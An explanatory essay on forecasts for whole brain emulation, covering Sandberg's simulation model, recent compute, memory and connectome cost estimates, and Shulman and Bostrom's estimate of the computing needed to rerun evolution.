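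The 2115 median therefore comes from a curve that fits its own data poorly. The S-curve in the main forecast is optimistic about the next few decades and pessimistic afterwards, while the exponential grows slowly throughout but never stops, so the 2115 median is not simply a more cautious version of the main forecast. Sandberg considered fitting separate exponentials to different periods and letting the latest, fastest one continue. He objected that a forecaster could then get almost any future growth rate by placing a break near the end of the data. With a faster exponential, the dates would also depend less on hardware and mainly on the guesses about scanning and neuroscience.

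### Computing per dollar in 2100

By 2100, nearly all the S-curves fitted to Koh and Magee's data have begun to level off. The median run gives 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS per dollar in that year, and the 90 percent range spans 37 orders of magnitude, from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46.

The top of the range corresponds to 3 × 10^52 instructions per second per dollar, which is physically absurd. Sandberg cited an estimate that a kilogram of matter using single atoms as bits could perform up to 10^40 operations per second. At that limit, a dollar would have to buy about three trillion kilograms of such computers. All his curves have ceilings, but the fitting process sets them without accounting for physical limits.

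The range is so wide because the data stop before any levelling off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, later showed that the early part of an S-curve provides a lot of information about its growth rate but very little about its ceiling. In one of their examples, curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 match exactly until they approach those ceilings, so even perfect early measurements couldn't distinguish them. Koh and Magee's data show progress speeding up, and that part of the curve provides the least information about the ceiling.

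Comparing the two datasets leads to the same conclusion. With Nordhaus's data, the median for 2100 is 6.4 × 10^8 MSOPS per dollar, about 12 orders of magnitude lower than with the other dataset, and the 90 percent range is 77,000 to 4.9 × 10^18. The comparison is rough, because the scale on one of Nordhaus's graphs appears to be off by about seven orders of magnitude, but correcting an error of that size would still leave a difference of at least five. The datasets therefore seem to imply very different ceilings, even though AI Impacts found that both draw heavily on the same earlier collection by Hans Moravec.

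The ceilings are also more likely to be too low than too high in a typical fit. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, fitted logistic curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. The low end of the Nordhaus range may already be an example. AI chips at the end of 2025 delivered about 88,000 million 16-bit operations per second per dollar, slightly more than the 77,000 million standard operations that this scenario allows for 2100. This comparison overstates the chips' performance, because a standard operation uses 32 bits, but 75 years remain for further progress. If the ceilings are biased downwards, the failure rates of 20 and 51 percent are too high.

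The projections of MIPS per dollar in 2100 span 37 orders of magnitude, but the quartiles for the arrival date are only 27 years apart because most successful runs meet their hardware requirement while the curve is still climbing. Those runs succeed at the same date whether the curve later levels off at 10^20 or 10^40 MIPS per dollar. The ceiling mainly affects how many runs fail and how many barely succeed at a late date. The median date is therefore better supported than the failure rate, but it still depends on the curve continuing to steepen as it did after 2000, and Coyle and Hampton found that the fall in computing costs slowed after the mid-2010s.

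Sandberg also questioned whether the model should include a ceiling. Physical limits apply to computing speed per kilogram or per joule, but they don't necessarily set a minimum price, since a rich enough civilisation could afford enormous amounts of material and energy. The fixed budget also makes the model more pessimistic, because a run that fails when $1 billion never buys enough computing might succeed if the largest research budgets kept growing with the world economy.

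### Energy

Sandberg separately forecast energy use, because a computer that someone can afford to buy may still cost too much to run. He again fitted S-curves to resampled data, this time for the historical improvement in computations per joule, known as Koomey's law. In most runs, an emulation required far more power than a biological brain uses, and in some it required more than the world's entire electricity production at the time. The problem is worst for early emulations limited by hardware. If neuroscience delays their arrival by decades, emulations can run on much more efficient machines.

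Those later machines may be implausibly efficient, because after 2050 the energy curves increasingly approach or pass the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing a bit must dissipate. Progress would then have to slow unless computers switched to reversible operations, which avoid erasing information. Cooling would help only a little, because going from room temperature to 3 kelvin lowers the limit by a factor of a hundred and the refrigeration uses energy.

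The model's arrival dates ignore the cost of energy, so an emulation counts as having arrived even if no power grid could support it. The model also samples the energy curve independently of the hardware curve, although the same advances in chips would probably improve both. Some runs therefore combine very cheap processors with very poor efficiency, which exaggerates the extremes. Sandberg concluded that energy could constrain emulations around the middle of the century, and allowing for it would make some of the early dates later.

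### Overshoot

If hardware is ready before the other parts of the project, it keeps getting cheaper until they are ready too. Sandberg measured the result as overshoot, the number of emulations that $1 million can run when the first one becomes possible. He chose $1 million because an emulation costing about that much would begin to compete economically with a human worker.

In the example run above, $30 million could pay for one emulation in 2055, but neuroscience was not ready until 2075. If computing per dollar grew tenfold every five years, $30 million would buy enough hardware for 10,000 emulations by 2075. The overshoot, which is the number of emulations that $1 million would buy, is about 330. A project could instead use the extra computing to run fewer emulations at higher speed, as far as the brain's activity can be divided among processors.

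If hardware arrives last, the overshoot can't exceed 1, because the project can only just afford a single emulation. It can be as low as 0.001 if that emulation costs $1 billion. The other cases have no such limit. Most of the runs in the densest part of Sandberg's distribution have an overshoot below 1,000, but he reports values of several billion for the upper quarter and 10^16 for the upper tenth. The largest values occur when the brain is simple to emulate and the scientific breakthrough comes very late. Sandberg was unsure how much weight such runs deserve, and they depend on the same poorly known ceilings that produce the enormous range for 2100.

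The idea of overshoot comes from an earlier argument about artificial intelligence. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the claim that computers with more processing power than a brain will be cheap within a few decades, that software for human-level AI will follow within another two decades, and that such AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of their talk, Sandberg (2010) accepted the first step as plausible and focused on the second, since people can have fast hardware without knowing how to write the software. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Some of the work may have to be done in sequence, in which case 10,000 researchers couldn't do in one year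 what 1,000 do in ten.

Shulman and Sandberg then considered what happens when the first human-level AI appears. If hardware was the obstacle, the first system uses nearly all the computing its developers can afford, and further growth has to wait for more hardware. If software was the obstacle, hardware has already improved past the necessary level (a "hardware overhang"), so the developers can immediately run many copies or much faster ones. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early arrival would be relatively gradual and a late one abrupt, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and gradual. The 2010 summary extends the idea to emulation, with neuroscience taking the place of software.

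The simulation supports this argument's claim that the last obstacle determines how abrupt the change is, which follows directly from the definition of overshoot. It complicates the rest of the argument, because runs limited by hardware tend to arrive later than the others, so late, gradual arrivals are common. The 2010 argument rested on the assumption that hardware would soon be sufficient, so only software could cause a long delay. In the simulation, a demanding level of detail or a low ceiling can delay hardware for many decades, while the assumption that serious research starts within 30 years keeps scanning and much of the neuroscience relatively early.

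The last obstacle to be overcome also affects how much warning society gets, since animal emulations give early notice only if hardware is the limit. If neuroscience is the limit, a breakthrough could follow a long period of no apparent progress, when few people were watching the field. If scanning is the limit, society might end up with many emulations copied from the few brains that had been scanned.

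### How much rests on guesses

Sandberg advised readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model largely combines probability distributions that he had guessed. Only the hardware and energy curves are fitted to historical data. The level of detail comes from the opinions of a small workshop, and the budget range is not based on funding data. The equally influential assumptions about research imply that scanning is ready in about 2041 on average, which helps explain why it is so rarely the last part to arrive. Better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience, but the model leaves out that effect.

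Running 100,000 scenarios calculates the consequences of the guesses precisely but doesn't reduce this uncertainty. The spread of results includes only the possibilities that Sandberg built in. In each of the three versions, the middle half of the successful runs spans 27 or 28 years, yet the medians are as much as 56 years apart. The main version gives a one-in-four chance of a date after 2080, if emulation happens at all, while with the exponential curve most of the probability falls after 2100.

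Sandberg wrote that other datasets and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". That is fair for his broader conclusion that emulation could go from very unlikely to quite likely within a few decades, which holds for the successful runs in all three versions, but the estimated arrival date does change drastically. The model's more lasting use is that it keeps its assumptions separate, so someone with better evidence about scanning, budgets or the required level of detail can change one distribution and see how both the date and the overshoot respond.

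## Estimates of emulation hardware in 2025 and 2026

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts operations in much the same way as the 2008 roadmap, but it derives the number of operations per update from the equations of two specific models of neurons and synapses. The count covers only running a finished emulation. Fitting the model to experimental data may also take a lot of computing, but there are no reliable general figures for how much.

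### Two model brains

The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs, gradually lose charge and fire when their voltage crosses a threshold. In the more detailed model, each neuron has five compartments that follow the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and its synapses briefly strengthen or weaken after use. Both models leave out neuromodulators, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and long-term changes in synapses, so neither could form new memories.

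Running the detailed model of a human brain in real time takes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong that works from the 2025 report. The memo assumes 86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 steps a second, and attributes 98 percent of the computation to synapses. That comes to about 8 FLOP per synapse and 330 per neuron at each step.

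The total is far below the roadmap's 10^22 FLOP/s for electrophysiology, mainly because the roadmap divides each neuron into many more compartments. Five per neuron gives 4.3 × 10^11 compartments in all, compared with the roadmap's 10^15.

The fly's speed in the table is calculated from the memo's computing requirements per neuron and synapse. The mouse and human figures come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the report's online summary.

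| Brain | Neurons | FLOP/s for real time | Working memory | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | about 4.5 × 10^12 | fits on one GPU | one GPU |
| Mouse | 70 million | 5 to 10 × 10^15 | 1 to 2 terabytes | small cluster |
| Human | 86 billion | about 10^19 | 1 to 3 petabytes | very large cluster |

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites Colossus, a cluster that xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At that peak, it could run seven human emulations. But the peak depends on circuits that multiply dense matrices, and the memo argues that brain simulation can't use them because its calculations are too sparse and irregular. Without those circuits, an H100 performs 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, and the cluster could run only about half of one emulation.

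### Moving data

Even the lower figure assumes that the chips are always busy. Before a chip can perform the 8 operations for a synapse, it has to fetch the synapse's current state from memory. The memo estimates that a human emulation would have to move 27 × 10^18 bytes a second, or 16 bytes for each update. An H100 can do about 20 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but this workload requires only half an operation per byte. If every value came from main memory, the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 95 percent of the time.

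This imbalance has been growing for decades. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, peak arithmetic speed has improved about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes 4.2, 9.8 and 13.7 years, respectively. Memory capacity has also lagged. El Capitan, a current American supercomputer, is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only 540 times the memory.

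The largest test so far comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation of 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30. Each GPU's 16 gigabytes of memory largely determined how many neurons it could hold.

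A rough count suggests that arithmetic caused little of the slowdown. At 100 operations per neuron per step and 1,000 steps a second, updating the neurons in real time takes about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and delivering the spikes at the lowest firing rate adds about 10^15. The machine's nominal speed was about 10^17 FLOP/s. If arithmetic had been the only limit, the model could have run about ten times faster than a living brain instead of 65 times slower.

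Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion from scaling experiments in *Digital Twin Brain*, an engineering paper on the same system. They attribute the problem to the brain's uneven wiring. Some small regions have up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as others, so a few GPUs handle far more traffic than the rest, and every GPU has to wait for the slowest before starting the next step. Assigning neurons to GPUs more carefully cut the heaviest traffic by up to half.

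Wang and Aimone (2024) noted in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the Fudan run, that it covered about a tenth of the brain's synapses using about a tenth of the speed of an exascale machine (10^18 FLOP/s). They concluded that the largest computers are roughly big enough to model every synapse. That is reasonable if the simulation may run slower than real time. Running ten times as many synapses in real time, at the same efficiency, would take 650 to 1,190 times the Fudan hardware, or about 10^20 FLOP/s of nominal speed.

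The run is also far from an emulation. Lu and colleagues estimated the wiring from MRI scans of one author's brain, and MRI can't show individual connections. They gave neurons at most about 1,000 synapses on average, while real ones may have 10,000. They also left out learning and the delays between neurons. After tuning, the simulated blood-oxygen signals matched the resting scans with a correlation of 0.93. During a picture-rating task, the average correlation across the brain was 0.53. Many different sets of connections could produce such coarse signals, so the match is weak evidence that the model's neurons behave like real ones.

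### The cost of a real-time emulation

At 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, reaching 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s would take about 209,000 H100s. At about $26,000 each, they would cost $5.4 billion, excluding networking, buildings and electricity. Reducing that to $1 million requires a 5,400-fold improvement in price-performance. This would take 21 years, until about 2047, if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, or 31 years, until about 2057, if it doubles every 2.5 years. A project with $1 billion could afford the chips in four to six years.

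Other recent estimates of the number of chips are far lower. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), an essay by the 2025 report's project lead, estimates about 20 GPUs for a mouse simulation and 20,000 for a human one. The memo estimates 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents for a human. The table applies the same price and trends to each count.

| Estimate for a human brain | Chips | Cost | Years to $1 million, doubling every 1.7 years | Years to $1 million, doubling every 2.5 years |
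|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed model, arithmetic only | 209,000 | $5.4 billion | 21 | 31 |
| Same model, high estimate with memory traffic | 1,000,000 | $26 billion | 25 | 37 |
| Schons | 20,000 | $520 million | 15 | 23 |
| The 2026 memo | 10,000 to 40,000 | $260 million to $1 billion | 14 to 17 | 20 to 25 |

Schons's count of 20,000 GPUs follows from different assumptions about the chips. He describes the neurons as the simplest possible but cites about 10^19 FLOP/s for the human brain, close to the detailed model's total. Each GPU would have to supply 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, over seven times what an H100 can do without its matrix circuits. The memory requirement of 1 to 3 petabytes fits better, at 50 to 150 gigabytes per GPU. His figure is therefore best read as the number of chips that can hold the model, and he says they would spend most of their time moving data.

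The memo reaches a similar number by changing how the emulation runs. The usual method updates every synapse at every step, but almost all of those updates change nothing because cortical neurons fire only 1 to 5 times a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which the memo estimates makes the simulation 10 to 50 times faster. Using 16-bit numbers further doubles the speed, while adding long-term learning roughly doubles the work. The resulting estimate is between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s.

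The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* presents a more optimistic view of event-driven updating, which lowers its estimates for the detailed model by "several orders of magnitude". A reduction that large is hard to reconcile with the memo's breakdown. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously, so they still need an update at every step, and they account for 2 percent of the original work. Even if synapses required no computation, the total couldn't fall by more than a factor of 50. According to the report, the gains also shrink in densely connected networks with high firing rates, and few GPU programs support the method.

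Event-driven updating doesn't reduce the memory needed, because silent synapses still have to be stored. With learning included, the memo estimates the stored state at 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 of them. The memo's central figure of 20,000 chips is enough only if the emulation can discard many of its weakest synapses, and the memo describes its estimate of those savings as poorly grounded.

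When memory determines the number of chips, cost forecasts should extend the trend in memory per dollar rather than the price of arithmetic. Between the Earth Simulator and El Capitan, memory grew tenfold about every 7.3 years. If memory per dollar improved at that rate, 20,000 chips' worth of memory would take 20 years to fall to $1 million, compared with 15 years on the faster arithmetic trend. The comparison is rough because it ignores what the two supercomputers cost.

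A rich enough buyer, however, can already get the hardware. The memo cites a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026, and 209,000 of these would be about half a percent of that total.

### Recording and mapping the brain

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better emulations. The best evidence is the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. According to Schons, a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but there is still no faithful emulation of it, and faster computers would not fix that.

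A wiring diagram, or connectome, shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires. Researchers must infer these properties from recordings of living brains, and they have never recorded all the neurons of any animal at single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about half the worm's neurons and, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish brain. Many of these recordings are also too slow to detect individual spikes.

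The formula for hardware dates can also be applied to recording. Schons reports that electrodes in the 1980s sampled about five cells 200 times a second, while optical methods now sample a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 2 × 10^7 measurements a second. Sampling every human neuron 200 times a second would take 1.7 × 10^13 measurements a second, 5.9 orders of magnitude more. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts the growth of data acquisition at roughly fivefold per decade. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 85 years. Schons's figures imply faster growth, which would close it in about 55 years.

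The waits may be even longer than that, because light doesn't penetrate far into brain tissue and electrodes damage it. Schons expects researchers working on large brains to infer activity from structure and molecules instead of recording every neuron. He calls this approach speculative and underexplored.

It is clearer how to produce wiring maps, but they are expensive. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for small animals such as flies. Rodent neurons are larger and more branched, and Schons gives a cost of about $1,000 per neuron just for proofreading, which means correcting the errors software makes when it traces each cell. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a total cost of about one cent per neuron.

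In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would need $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough, although elsewhere in the essay he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Laboratories can expand brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses, and the non-profit E11 Bio labels neurons with proteins that give each neuron a distinct colour. Google's tracing software, PATHFINDER, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That reduction alone would lower the Wellcome estimate for proofreading to between $90 million and $260 million.

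Schons scales up a thousandfold to estimate that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. The memo estimates about $4 billion for scanning with an optimised version of the swelling method, but this assumes microscopes that combine the speed of one existing system with the resolution of another. A map would therefore cost from slightly less than the $5.4 billion for chips to nearly twenty times that amount.

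Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, argues that structural data have improved so much that building and validating models from them is now harder than collecting them. The worm also fits this view, since its wiring has been available for decades. Whether the main difficulty is collecting data or building models, buying more processors would do little to bring the first emulation closer.

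### Current forecast dates

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly brain or a similarly small one within three to eight years, if somebody invests about $100 million. If that works, he guesses that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says that the costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could come ten years later and the human one 20 to 50 years later.

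These dates come from conversations with experts and from trends in several technologies. The late 2040s happen to match the 2047 hardware date above, but Schons's project could afford its computers long before then. The budget is also tight, since tens of billions for the entire project is less than he estimates the first human connectome would cost at current equipment prices. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, gave similar estimates of three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish and "a few decades" for humans. These estimates add little independent support, because one of the institute's investigators, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote the 2025 report.

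The forecasts also concern a generic brain, built from the data of many individuals. Copying a particular person would require more.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because so many steps involve handling tissue. The memo estimates that even if AI systems could do all the intellectual work, growing neurons and learning their rules would take 3 to 12 months, testing on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4 months, mostly in sequence. It puts the total at about six months if everything works the first time, but gives more than a year as the more likely outcome. Much of the difference between these forecasts depends on whether the decades in Schons's estimate are mainly research time, which AI could shorten, or mainly laboratory time and fundraising.

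### What could make hardware the limit again

These hardware estimates all assume that fairly simple neuron models are enough. Wang and Aimone speculate that adding learning, random behaviour at synapses and realistic dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's inputs) could push the requirement far beyond today's machines. These additions differ greatly in how much hardware they would need.

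Modeling dendrites could require much more computation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. Going from 5 to 500 would raise the computation for neurons from about 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That would only triple the total for a program that updates everything at every step, but it would eliminate the reduction in computation from event-driven updating. For a rough comparison, Schons estimates that a mouse brain with the simplest neurons needs about 20 GPUs, while the biophysically detailed simulation of the whole mouse cortex described in Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* ran on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer.

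Emulating the brain in molecular detail (the roadmap's metabolome level) needs 10^25 FLOP/s, 5.9 orders of magnitude more than the 2025 report's detailed model. Closing that gap would take 33 years if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years and 49 years if it doubles every 2.5. Even a project that could spend $5.4 billion on chips would have to wait until about 2059 at the faster rate or 2075 at the slower one, again later than Schons's date of the late 2040s.

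Long-term learning is the most likely reason to need such detail. The memo notes that drugs, sleep and small genetic differences change how people learn, so the rules by which synapses change probably depend on molecular machinery. An emulation might not have to simulate that machinery all the time. If researchers could summarise its effects in a simple rule for each type of neuron, learning would only double the memory and arithmetic required, as the memo assumes.

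Finding those rules could itself require a lot of computing. The memo considers two methods, measuring cultured neurons in the laboratory and simulating parts of synapses molecule by molecule. One million laboratory measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Simulation currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, although each simulated measurement probably yields more information. If laboratory methods prove too limited, cheaper computing could matter more for working out how to build an emulation than for running one.

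## Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 estimate for rerunning evolution

An evolutionary search needs no brain recordings or wiring maps, which are now the main obstacles to emulation, but it needs far more computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much while examining a claim by Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers that, because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do the same, probably within this century.

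There are two versions of the claim. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success shows only that the problem isn't extremely hard, and engineers may solve it by any method. Moravec compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects demonstrated long before people built aircraft. This version doesn't specify an amount of computing, so a hardware trend can't give it a date. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers rerun the search itself:

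1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce, meaning that its appearance did not take extraordinary luck.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to apply as much selection as our ancestors went through, on a human timescale.
4. Therefore, evolutionary search will before long produce results comparable to evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

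Only premise 3 is about hardware, but premise 2 affects how much hardware is needed. If evolution succeeded by luck, engineers might have to repeat the search many times before it worked.

### Rebuilding the estimate

Engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells, because their computers run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom therefore started with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. This excludes most organisms from the count, since the world has about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other prokaryotes but only 10^19 insects. It could also exclude something useful, as the computer scientist Eric Baum has argued that some developments relevant to AI came earlier, in the way the genome is organised.

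Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals, because scoring a candidate plausibly means simulating its brain. They assumed that each of the 10^19 insects alive at any one time has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, which makes 10^24 insect neurons. They multiplied this by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals, small crustaceans and everything else, for a total of 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming they had fewer than 10^18 neurons combined.

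Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running these neurons a billion times faster than in nature, which takes as much computing power as running 10^34 neurons at normal speed. Shulman and Bostrom used figures from the 2008 roadmap for the computing power needed to simulate each neuron.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole search |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
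| Very simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neuron | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 |
| Neuron with many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

The published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top agrees with the table, but the bottom is a thousand times too low.

Shulman and Bostrom don't derive the two ends separately, so the cause is a guess. They wrote that abstract models could reduce the computation needed to simulate a simple neuron by two to three orders of magnitude. Reducing 10^37 by three orders of magnitude gives 10^34, and doing so again gives 10^31. They may have applied the reduction twice, or applied it once to the 10^34 neurons after forgetting that each needs 1,000 FLOP/s.

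A minimum of 10^31 FLOP/s is not believable because, spread over 10^34 neurons, it allows only 0.001 FLOP/s per neuron, or 100 FLOP/s for a whole fruit fly brain. The corrected minimum of 1 FLOP/s per neuron is still optimistic, since it implies that a human brain needs only 10^11 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Moravec's low estimate.

The compute estimates for simple and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons may also be too low, because they leave out synapses. With synapses included, the detailed fly model from 2025 needs about 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, the search would need about 3 × 10^41 FLOP/s, which is well inside the published range but 30 times the Hodgkin-Huxley figure.

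The neuron count is probably too high, as Shulman and Bostrom intended. *How many neurons are there?* (2018), a survey of animal populations, notes that most of the 10^19 "insects" are mites and springtails. A springtail may have only about 5,800 neurons. The survey estimates that land arthropods have 10^23 neurons or slightly more, that nematode worms and fish have similar numbers, and that the world total is 10^23 to 10^24.

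The survey also estimates the total over the history of life, in neuron-years (one neuron living for one year). If neuron numbers reached their present level when insects evolved 470 million years ago, the total is about 1.1 × 10^32. If they followed the total mass of plants and animals, it is at most 6.8 × 10^32. Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give 10^34, 15 to 90 times as much. The survey's stated error is about a factor of ten, and even its lower figure is too high to explain 10^31 at 1 FLOP/s per neuron.

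### Would a century of Moore's law be enough?

Shulman and Bostrom compared their range with the 10^16 FLOP/s of Japan's K computer, then the world's fastest. Ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to improve tenfold. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap.

At the published minimum, the claim that a century would not close the gap is only just true. The gap is 15 orders of magnitude, which would take 100.5 years to close, until about 2112. A century provides 14.9 orders of magnitude, so the claim holds by six months, far less than the rounding in any of the inputs. Correcting the minimum adds the three missing orders of magnitude, which widens the gap to 18. That adds 20 years, for a total of 121, until 2133, and makes the claim considerably stronger. At the top of the range, the gap is 28 orders of magnitude and would take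 188 years to close, until 2200.

A larger project could offset the correction. Shulman and Bostrom allowed that more machines, specialised chips or longer runs might contribute "only a few more orders of magnitude". Using a thousand K computers would shorten the wait by 20 years, returning the corrected minimum to 100 years and lowering the published one to 80. The claim therefore holds for simple neurons and anything more detailed, but may not hold for the most abstract models.

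It also depends on applying the trend for ordinary computers to a supercomputer's speed. On the roadmap's supercomputer trend, with a tenfold gain every 3.7 years, the corrected minimum takes 67 years and the top of the range 104, so a century would be enough for nearly the whole range. But part of that trend came from buying bigger machines, and no budget could keep growing like that for a century. The slower trend is therefore the better choice, even without considering how to power such a machine.

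### Savings from directed selection

All these figures are for a search as wasteful as natural evolution. Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to do much better, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, rather than intelligence itself. A bigger brain uses more energy and delays maturity. Much of natural selection also acts on other traits, such as immune systems, which have to keep adapting because parasites do. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and evolution has no way to use the effects of one mutation to predict the likely effects of similar ones.

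In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman gave an example of how strongly evolution can select against learning. If half of a population of small mammals dies every three months, only about one in a thousand will live to 30 months, so a brain that needs 30 months of learning to become useful is almost always wasted. A computer search can let every candidate finish learning, and ten times as much learning takes only about ten times as much computing.

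Engineers could also set intelligence tests that gradually get harder, and change the rate of variation when the search gets stuck. They might not need to simulate whole lives. Many AI programs already develop in abstract settings such as simple games, and a short test could reveal a candidate's ability with far less computing than a lifetime of brain activity. A sceptic could reply that general intelligence evolves only in a realistic world, which would take more computing to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

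Such savings could become very large because they multiply. To take an example with invented numbers, if only one part in a thousand of natural selection favoured intelligence, directing all of it there might save three orders of magnitude. Testing each candidate for an hour instead of a year would save almost four more. Together these would bring the date forward by about 46 years. Nobody has measured the real values for a search that ends in human-level intelligence. The savings might also overlap, since a short test could miss abilities that appear only over a long life.

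Shulman and Bostrom therefore declined to give an estimate. They wrote that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". The table shows the wait, in years from 2012, at 6.7 years per order of magnitude.

| Requirement before savings | No savings | 5 orders saved | 10 orders saved | 25 orders saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP/s (published minimum) | 100 | 67 | 34 | none |
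| 10^34 (corrected minimum) | 121 | 87 | 54 | none |
| 10^37 (simple neurons) | 141 | 107 | 74 | none |
| 10^40 (Hodgkin-Huxley neurons) | 161 | 127 | 94 | none |
| 10^44 (many compartments) | 188 | 154 | 121 | 20 |

With simple neuron models, computational savings of 5 orders of magnitude would make the search feasible in the 22nd century, while savings of 25 would have put it within reach of the K computer, with four orders of magnitude to spare. The difference between those savings equals 134 years of hardware progress. A one-year error in the time hardware takes to improve tenfold shifts the forecast by 21 years if there are no savings, and by less if there are some. Hardware would have to improve at about half the assumed rate to shift the forecast as much as the uncertainty about savings does.

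More precise data on chip prices would therefore do little to improve this forecast. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the computational savings would be large enough to support premise 3, so they relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty. That argument still requires premise 2, so both versions depend on how much luck evolution involved.

### Evolution's luck

The estimate covers evolution on one planet, so it is an upper bound only if one planet is usually enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom described two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it.

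A civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet whether intelligence was easy or hard to evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably be living on a planet without it, so finding it in bats and dolphins is evidence that it isn't, whereas people could not have found themselves on a planet where intelligence never evolved.

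If intelligence rarely evolves, the search needs more compute, just as it would if each neuron took more compute to simulate. If it evolves on one planet in a million, engineers would need around a million reruns, which adds six orders of magnitude to the compute required and 40 years to the wait. At one planet in 10^1000, the extra wait would be 6,700 years, and no plausible reduction in the compute needed would make up for it. A computer that matches all the selection in Earth's history might therefore still produce nothing more intelligent than an insect.

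### How much luck the evidence allows

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom worked through the two leading approaches. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved civilisations. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence also favours theories on which more observers exist, other things equal.

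Suppose God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. Someone discovers that her room is among the first ten. Everyone would be in such a room after heads, but only 1 percent of people would be after tails, so self-sampling makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Self-indication adds a factor of 100 in favor of tails, because 100 times as many people would exist after tails, and this cancels the first factor and makes the odds even.

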